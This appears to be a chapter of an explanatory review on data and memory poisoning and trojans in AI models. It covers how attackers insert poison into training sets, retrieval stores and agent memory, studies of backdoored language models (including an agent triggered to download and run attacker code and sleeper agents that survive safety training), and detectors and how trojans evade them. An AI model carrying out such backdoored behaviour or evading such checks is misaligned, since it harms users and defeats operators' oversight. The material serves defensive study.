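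MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also has a category for memory poisoning, and Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* notes that the behaviour Microsoft reported belongs there. *A Survey on Agentic Security* keeps the word "poisoning" but separates poisoning memory at inference time from poisoning a model during training. This is probably the clearest usage, since it keeps the familiar name without implying that the model's weights have changed.

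There is also a practical reason to give memory poisoning a separate entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents which write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

### One false fact in three places

Suppose the false fact is that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. What an attacker gains from it, and what the operator has to do about it, depends on where he puts it:

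| | In training data | In a retrieval store or agent memory | In a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | Anyone whose text enters the dataset before training | Anyone who can edit a source document, use an agent with shared memory, or get an agent to read and save something | The user, or someone whose text the user pastes in |
| How long it lasts | As long as the weights do, unless later training removes it | Until someone deletes it or newer entries crowd it out | Until the conversation ends |
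| Whom it affects | Potentially every user of the model, and of models adapted from it | Everyone who shares the store and asks a related question; one person, if the memory is private | That conversation |
| How to remove it | Retrain, or replace the model | Delete the entry and any copies | Start again |

The retrieval store is closer to the prompt than to training data in how it works and how an operator repairs it. Poisoning it can have nearly the same reach and duration as poisoning training data, and may be easier because the attacker does not have to wait for a training run.

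Poisoned memory is also harder to remove than the argument from deletion suggests. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may save a record of having done so, and that record can carry the instruction into later tasks. In the *MemoryDojo* tests of A-MEM with tuned instructions, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one such record. An operator who deleted only the original entry would leave these records in memory.

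The operator also has to recognise the poisoned entry. Sunil and colleagues had a language model give each new memory a trust score and stored only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned. This happened even though the system could check the agent's answers against the correct ones in the dataset, which a hospital would not have.

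## Does poison planted in pretraining reach deployed language models?

An attacker who wants a chatbot to claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI can plant the claim in the chatbot's retrieval store and may see the result the same day. To get the claim into the model's weights, the attacker has to publish it where a developer might collect it as training data, perhaps a year before the model is deployed. The developer may never collect it, may filter it out, or may undo its effect with further training.

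### Who can write to each stage of training

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the developer gathers a huge collection of text and splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is

$$E(w, D) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\,(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1};\, w)$$

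where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model trained only this way can continue a text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add these habits through several kinds of fine-tuning, known together as *post-training*.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web | Anyone who can publish text where a crawler will find it |
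| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions paired with good answers | Staff, contractors, and anyone who uploads to a public dataset that the developer uses |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | The people or models that compare the answers |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Tasks that a program can score | Whoever writes the tasks and the scoring program |

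Pretraining data is the easiest training data for an outsider to reach, but poison planted there has to survive every later stage of training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) notes that developers often check post-training data by hand, which nobody can do for trillions of tokens of web text.

### Getting text into the dataset

Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this.

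The first attack works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains on the dataset downloads the pictures later. In the meantime some domains expire, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses. In 2022, 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, were on expired domains. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of the list, about 40,000 pictures, would have cost $60. Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

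The second way is to edit Wikipedia. Developers download snapshots, which Wikipedia made twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise it just before then. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, and the snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below that figure.

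These gaps have closed only partly. Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the original pictures, so a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. But the check also fails when a website has only resized a picture. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the attack became public had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until editors had time to find vandalism. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

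Neither remedy applies to the open web, which supplies most of the text. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, makes up 97%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied whether an attacker could reach a dataset by posting comments on other people's websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced the comments in their copies with planted text and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3. The planted text survived on 71.9% of these pages when the software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality:

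$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of them (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, he would have to try about 190,000 pages, including pages without comments. If he tried only pages with comments, he would need about 6,300, provided he could post on all of them and the crawler visited them afterwards.

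Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, so their estimate leaves out the effect of moderators and many spam filters. It also depends on one dataset's filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. They found that placing text on other people's pages through advertisements would not work, because the text that the crawler saves does not include the words in advertisements.

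### How many documents are enough?

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier studies usually measured poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, mostly poisoned 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack had to poison a fixed share of it, attacking a very large model would be impractical.

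Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which let them vary the amount of data without changing the model's size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

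Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. The trojan was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of the model's output, which is roughly the inverse of the probability of a typical token. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

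The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Their share of the training data was very different for the smallest and largest models:

| Model | Training tokens | Share of poison with 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

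The attack on the largest model succeeded with 250 poisoned documents, even though that model saw nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attack would have needed about 5,400.

One likely reason is that, as with the one-pixel classifier, the clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to directly change how the model responds to the trigger. But a language model's weights also serve other purposes, so clean training may change the trojan by accident. Souly and colleagues poisoned a partly trained model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. When they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell.

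The result may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than 13 billion weights and in many cases learn from more than 20 tokens per weight. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and a more complex one may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

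The number of documents is also a poor measure of the amount of poison unless their length is known. The comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words. The two studies together do not show that 6,300 comments are enough to plant a trojan. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

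### Does later training remove the poison?

The early evidence conflicted. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that safety training did not reliably remove trojans they had planted in language models. However, they planted the trojans by fine-tuning finished models on a large amount of malicious data, which may leave a stronger trace than a few documents scattered through pretraining.

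Zhang and colleagues trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One trigger made the model write gibberish, in some cases for every prompt. Another made it repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. The third attack, on beliefs, had no trigger and biased the model towards a chosen product or a false fact for every user who asked. Later training did make a difference to the fourth attack, which was supposed to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The poisoned chatbots were no less safe than clean ones. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

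The gibberish trojan persisted even when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data, or a million tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so the two results are fairly consistent for this behaviour.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues asked whether poison could do more harm in an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison again made up 0.1% of the total. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. The attacker wanted the trigger to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from his server. He could change the program at any time without touching the model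 again.

The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers during ordinary work, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything at test time.

Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The other stated the rule connecting the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. Prose worked far better. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack success rate after all training was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with imitation conversations. They suggest that later training on clean conversations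 overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but not something the model has learned as a fact. Prose is also harder to filter out because it has no unusual format.

The results for poisoned prose, after all the later training, were as follows:

| Model size | Attack success rate, file path | Attack success rate, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
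| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The trojan survived later training, and clean fine-tuning made it more effective. The attack success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, which fine-tuning then taught it. Preference training made almost no further difference, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered the rate slightly. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and without the trigger they produced the malicious command on at most 0.06% of attempts.

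The figure of 92.7% needs some care. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If every attempt had the same chance $q$ of success, then

$$1 - (1-q)^{32} = 0.927$$

gives $q \approx 0.08$. A score of 92.7% is therefore compatible with a success rate of only 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs to succeed only once, which is reasonable for this attack. Their test also counted commands that the agent wrote. The harm depends on whether the surrounding software runs them, and an operator can isolate the agent or require a person's approval.

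The amount of poison is a larger obstacle. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents, not 250. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare-string trojan in the largest model worked on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as many documents, it worked on only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of these lower rates and attribute the drop to chance. They do not report results at these rates for the file-path trigger, which was much more effective. For now there is good evidence that a small, fixed number of documents can make a model produce gibberish, but not that it can reliably take over an agent.

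The studies also differ on how model size affects vulnerability. Larger models were more vulnerable in every setting that Hu and colleagues tried, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. They poisoned models to favour one company over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. Pretraining with 0.1% poison raised the preference for the chosen company by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million weights) and their largest (1.3 billion). After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest.

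The difference may come from the type of behaviour planted. A bias without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes directly, while a trojan responds to inputs that clean data rarely contain. But Zhang and colleagues saw biases survive in models of up to 7 billion weights, so this can't be the whole explanation. All these studies used models that are small by current standards, and neither trend will necessarily hold at the size of leading commercial models.

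### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

An attacker who can poison the fine-tuning data faces less later training that could weaken the poison. He may be a contractor who writes examples, or someone who uploads a dataset to a public site and waits for others to use it. Li and colleagues also list attackers who publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users download and combine with a model they already have.

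In *PoisonForge* (May 2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues measured how little poison such an attacker needs. They fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all came from a single type of task, such as writing a poem for a given title, and each answer mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a country. The attack needed no special trigger because the task itself brought out the behaviour.

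Eleven of the 12 models, each in its most vulnerable setting, included the attacker's content in more than 70% of new answers to that task. The average over all settings was 38.8%. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate, while asking for longer answers reduced it. On other tasks the content appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, and the models' scores on standard tests hardly changed. Training went over the same examples six times, which favoured the attacker. The success rate fell substantially when the developer made a simple change and trained the model to predict the instructions as well as the answers.

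Adding clean examples may protect a model less than expected. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A company that buys a large dataset therefore can't rely on the dataset's size for protection against one dishonest contributor.

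### Attempts outside the laboratory

The researchers in all these experiments poisoned their own models. There is much less evidence of real attempts. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and saw no sign of a deliberate attack. Their search covered only one poisoning method, and they finished it years before most current models existed.

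In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, an open campaign to poison scraped text. It asks website owners to direct AI companies' crawlers to text with deliberate errors, including faulty computer code. No published work seems to have measured the campaign's effect on any model. The 250 documents in the 2025 study all taught the same association between one trigger and one response, which a large collection of unrelated errors doesn't do. Such errors would be closer to ordinary noise, which large models tolerate fairly well, and a developer who recognised the source could discard all of the text. The campaign does show that some people want to poison models and are willing to publish poison at scale.

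State propaganda is a more ambiguous case. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda publishes huge numbers of articles that few people read, and some researchers suspect that they are meant for language models to ingest. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year found a rate of 5%, mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. Neither figure shows that the claims are in the models' weights, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and a false claim may have come from a page they retrieved. In that case the operator can simply block the website.

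Developers could partly answer this question by adding harmless trojans to the pretraining data of large models, in different amounts, and checking which ones still work at the end of training, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Such a test would show how well trojans persist in the models people use, with the developer's real filters and post-training, without anyone having to poison the public web.

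## Can an operator find a trojan in a deployed model?

The carmaker can safely leave it to its supplier to deal with trojans only if the supplier catches them or the carmaker can catch them when the model arrives. The obvious check is to test the model on labelled signs and count its mistakes, which the carmaker already does.

Suppose a share $q$ of the pictures available for testing contain the trigger, and the trojan always responds to it. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen pictures all lack the trigger is $(1-q)^n$. If one picture in 10,000 had a yellow square, a test with 30,000 pictures would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary pictures. Then $q = 0$, and the test will miss the trojan however many pictures it includes.

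Guessing the trigger doesn't help either. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 625 places for a 4-by-4 square, and if each pixel in the square is black or white, there are about 41 million possible triggers. With 256 shades of grey, there are $2^{128}$ possible triggers for each place. Methods for finding trojans therefore look for other changes that a trojan causes in the model or in its response to an input.

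### Searching for the smallest pattern

A trojan creates a shortcut to one class. An attacker would have to change much of a picture to make most models classify every sign as a speed-limit sign, but a small sticker may be enough in a trojaned model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for such a shortcut to each class in turn.

The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$, which is a full picture, and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping the pattern on a picture $x$ gives

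$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class $t$, and a set $X$ of clean pictures, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(A(x, m, \Delta);\, w),\; t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the stamped pictures to class $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. The defender adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the pictures. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pattern changes.

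This gives one mask size $s_t$ for each class. To decide whether a size is abnormally small, the defender computes an anomaly index:

$$\text{index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_u |s_u - \tilde{s}|}$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the median size. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the sizes for five classes are 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, the distances from it are 75, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The class with size 15 has an index of 75/14.8, or about 5. The method flags classes below the median whose index exceeds 2, so it flags this one.

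Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned models and a clean version of each. Four had trojans from poisoned data, and two were face models that Liu, Ma and colleagues had trojaned by retraining. Every trojaned model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. In two of the trojaned models, however, the method also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, 23 classes in one model and a single class in the other.

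The model with 23 false alarms recognises 1,283 people. If the mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29, would fall far enough below the median by chance to be flagged. The clean version of the model had no flagged classes, so the sizes evidently don't follow that distribution closely. Still, a threshold that works for a model with ten classes may produce too many false alarms in a model with a thousand.

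The recovered pattern can also help repair the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues stamped it on clean pictures, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained each model. The attack success rate fell from at least 97% to 6.7% or less in all six models. Retraining on clean pictures without the pattern left the rate above 93% for the four trojans from poisoned data, but reduced it to 10.9% and 0% for the other two. An operator therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a model on its own clean data removes a trojan.

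The search can miss several kinds of trojan. A large trigger requires a large mask, which may not stand out. If an attacker plants trojans for many classes, small masks become normal and the outlier test fails. A trigger that works only on stop signs does not provide a shortcut from every class, so the defender would have to search each pair of classes separately. Wang, Mei and colleagues add in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches are designed for fixed patterns of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture.

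The search can also find a "trigger" where there is no trojan. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a pattern that worked almost perfectly for a class that nobody had poisoned. On one set of small photographs, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane. An operator should also test the version of the model it will run. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), models passed Neural Cleanse at full precision, but in several cases it detected a trojan after the model was converted to fewer bits per weight.

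### Checking inputs as they arrive

An operator can also check the inputs instead of the model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that a good trigger works on almost any picture. It blends the incoming picture with other pictures, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. If the picture is clean, the model's answers vary across the blends. If it contains a trigger, the trigger often survives the blending and the model keeps giving the attacker's answer.

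Let $y_{n,i}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$th blend. With $N$ blends and $M$ classes, the measure is the average entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

A blend contributes 1.5 bits if the model gives it probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but only about 0.01 bits if the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. The operator measures $H$ for clean pictures, chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and rejects any picture whose $H$ falls below the threshold that gives that rate. The operator doesn't need trojaned examples or access to the weights.

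The formula for $H$ measures how unsure the model is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model confidently gave every blend a different answer, $H$ would be close to 0 and the method would reject a clean picture. That may be why the method did worst on handwritten digits, where even clean pictures averaged only about 0.2 bits.

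They tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 trojaned pictures for each. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean pictures, the method missed no trojaned pictures in four combinations and 1.85% in the fifth, which used a small square as the trigger on handwritten digits. They write that the miss rate was always below 1%, but their own results contradict this. For German traffic signs, ten blends were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 the model needed for an ordinary answer.

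A false alarm rate of 1% may still be too high. If one sign in a million carried a trigger, the carmaker would get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A car could respond to an alarm by slowing down and rechecking the sign, but the carmaker could not investigate every alarm.

This method also works on large triggers, which weaken Neural Cleanse. It works less well on triggers that affect only some classes, because blending in a picture from another class can switch them off. Gao and colleagues note that a trojan trained by stamping only one class, as Gu and colleagues did with stop signs, spreads to other classes unless the attacker prevents it. An attacker who knows about the check can also train the trojan to evade it. When Gao and colleagues tried this, clean pictures had abnormally high entropy, which an operator could notice. Costales and colleagues later matched the entropy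 of clean and trojaned inputs much more closely, and their attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2019 the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced a programme to find trojans in finished models, since buyers often can't see the training data. Research teams submitted detectors to the programme's contests, and evaluators tested them on collections of clean and trojaned models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept a public leaderboard.

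The first contest, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered sentiment analysis, object detection, malware, game-playing agents and, from April 2024, large language models. The final year also included contests in removing trojans, because discarding an expensive model is often impractical.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of detector. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect. The other searches for the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images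 often failed on text until their designers substantially reworked them.

The contests also turned up "natural trojans". A model trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. Finding a natural trojan is useful to an operator who wants a safe model, but it is a false alarm, like the airplane pattern, for one who wants to know whether the supplier is dishonest.

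Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can weaken a trojan but can't be certain that nothing remains. They call large language models a "security crisis" and say the range of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible. They recommend combining checks on the data and the supplier with tests before deployment, input filters and monitoring during use.

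### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant trojans that no efficient test will find, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

One proof shows that a trainer can hide a trojan from a defender who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer can take any model and add a step that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, outputs an answer the trainer chose. To find an input on which this model differs from the original, the defender would have to forge a signature. The proof doesn't cover defenders who can look inside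 the model, where the checking step may be visible.

The other proof holds even if the defender can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers a narrower class of models. In learning with *random features*, the early weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the last layer. The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm but draws the random numbers from a distribution to which he has a secret key. Distinguishing these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. Even a perfect record of the training data would not expose this trojan. A buyer could, however, insist that the random numbers come from a source the trainer doesn't control.

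Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. This worst-case result means that no detector can find every trojan, but existing detectors may still find many of those that people actually plant. The proof against a defender with full access doesn't cover ordinary deep networks or language models, and it assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers. Somebody who only contributes data has less power, a distinction reflected in the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

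The proofs also leave open whether a defender can remove a trojan without first detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in 2025, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that this is sometimes possible. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function $g$ of the input, and the model computes it correctly on nearly all random inputs. The operator wants the answer for an input $x$ that may contain a trigger. It draws a random $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts:

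$$g(x) = g(x + r) - g(r)$$

The model never receives $x$, and the random numbers hide the trigger. The operator can repeat this with other random numbers to guard against an occasional wrong answer. The method works only for tasks with a simple mathematical structure, which road-sign recognition is not known to have. Adding random pixel values to a picture of a stop sign usually produces an image that doesn't show any sign.

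### Scanning language models

A language model has no short list of classes to search, and its trigger can be any text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that instead extracts likely triggers from the model's own output. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the research paper behind it, found that trojaned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the scanner gives a model only the markers that normally open a conversation, the model may write out pieces of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

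The scanner cuts this text into candidate triggers and tests each one for other signs of a trojan. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger often activates the trojan too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. The defender needs the model's weights, but doesn't have to do any further training or know what the trojan does.

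Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 trojans that produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. Six other models had trojans that made them write insecure code, which differs each time. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of these six.

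These results suggest that Reese and colleagues were somewhat too pessimistic about language models, at least small ones with simple trojans. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Other researchers have tried different signals. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes from fine-tuning in a suspect model with those in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts to see whether a trigger appears. This method requires no access to the weights.

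Two more methods monitor a model in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) relies on a technique that many operators already use to save time, in which a small model drafts the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them. A trigger makes the large model depart from the draft, so it accepts fewer words. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far the meaning of an answer drifts from normal and checks the model's answers to known questions.

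| Method | Trojans found | False alarms | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with fixed outputs | 0 of 13 clean models | Varied outputs; triggers that identify a model's owner |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Every trojaned model in a run of 50 suspects | 2 of 6 clean models, none after rescaling | Narrower margins on models other than the one used to develop it |
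| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | A trigger in 2.16% of iterations | 2 of 1,185 clean iterations | Found nothing in one of six models |
| *SpecGuard* | At most 0.3% of triggered prompts looked clean | Mostly short, ordinary answers | Triggers that work only sometimes; a draft model with the same trojan |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | 92.5% accuracy | None | Evaluation on more models and other trojans left to future work |

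The rates are not comparable, because some count models and others count prompts or iterations. In the study of weights, both false alarms were clean models that had learned at a quarter of the usual rate, which shows that a detector can mistake an unusual training history for an attack.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on a model producing poisoned text when it writes freely, but only one of 512 samples from this model was related to the trojan. This tested only the scanner's first step, though the later steps can't score a trigger that is missing from the samples.

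*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good trojan without knowing the attacker's goal. A language model has many harmless behaviours that resemble trojans, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". Microsoft's scanner found most of the trojans in its tests without information about their purpose, which counts against the strong form of the post's claim. But the argument explains why a scanner can only flag suspected trojans. A person still has to decide whether a strange response is malicious, and it helps to know what an attacker would want from the system.

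Finding a trigger also doesn't make the behaviour easy to remove. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner only detects trojans, so the main remedy for a flagged model is to discard it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, so a defender who disabled them might leave the trojan working.

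### Triggers and adversarial examples

A defence against adversarial examples may not cover triggers, even though both arrive in the input. Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish the two by the fact that an attacker usually fits an adversarial example to one picture, whereas the same trigger works on many. Some adversarial patterns also work on most pictures, which is one reason why a trigger search can wrongly flag a clean model.

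The more important difference for a defender is size. Much work on adversarial examples aims for a model whose answer does not change when someone alters each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$f(x + \delta;\, w) = f(x;\, w) \quad \text{whenever } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

A trigger can exceed this limit. In the one-pixel classifier, the corner pixel had a weight of 10, and a stop sign scored $-3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a change to the corner pixel adds at most 2 to the score, so the classifier still recognizes the stop sign. The trigger changes the pixel from 0 to 1, which adds 10. The classifier can therefore pass a test of small changes to that pixel and still contain the trojan.

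Adversarial training has the same gap if its examples contain only small changes. A guarantee against any change within a patch of a given size would cover triggers up to that size, but not larger ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a malicious trainer can produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though the trainer can make it misclassify any input by changing the input slightly.

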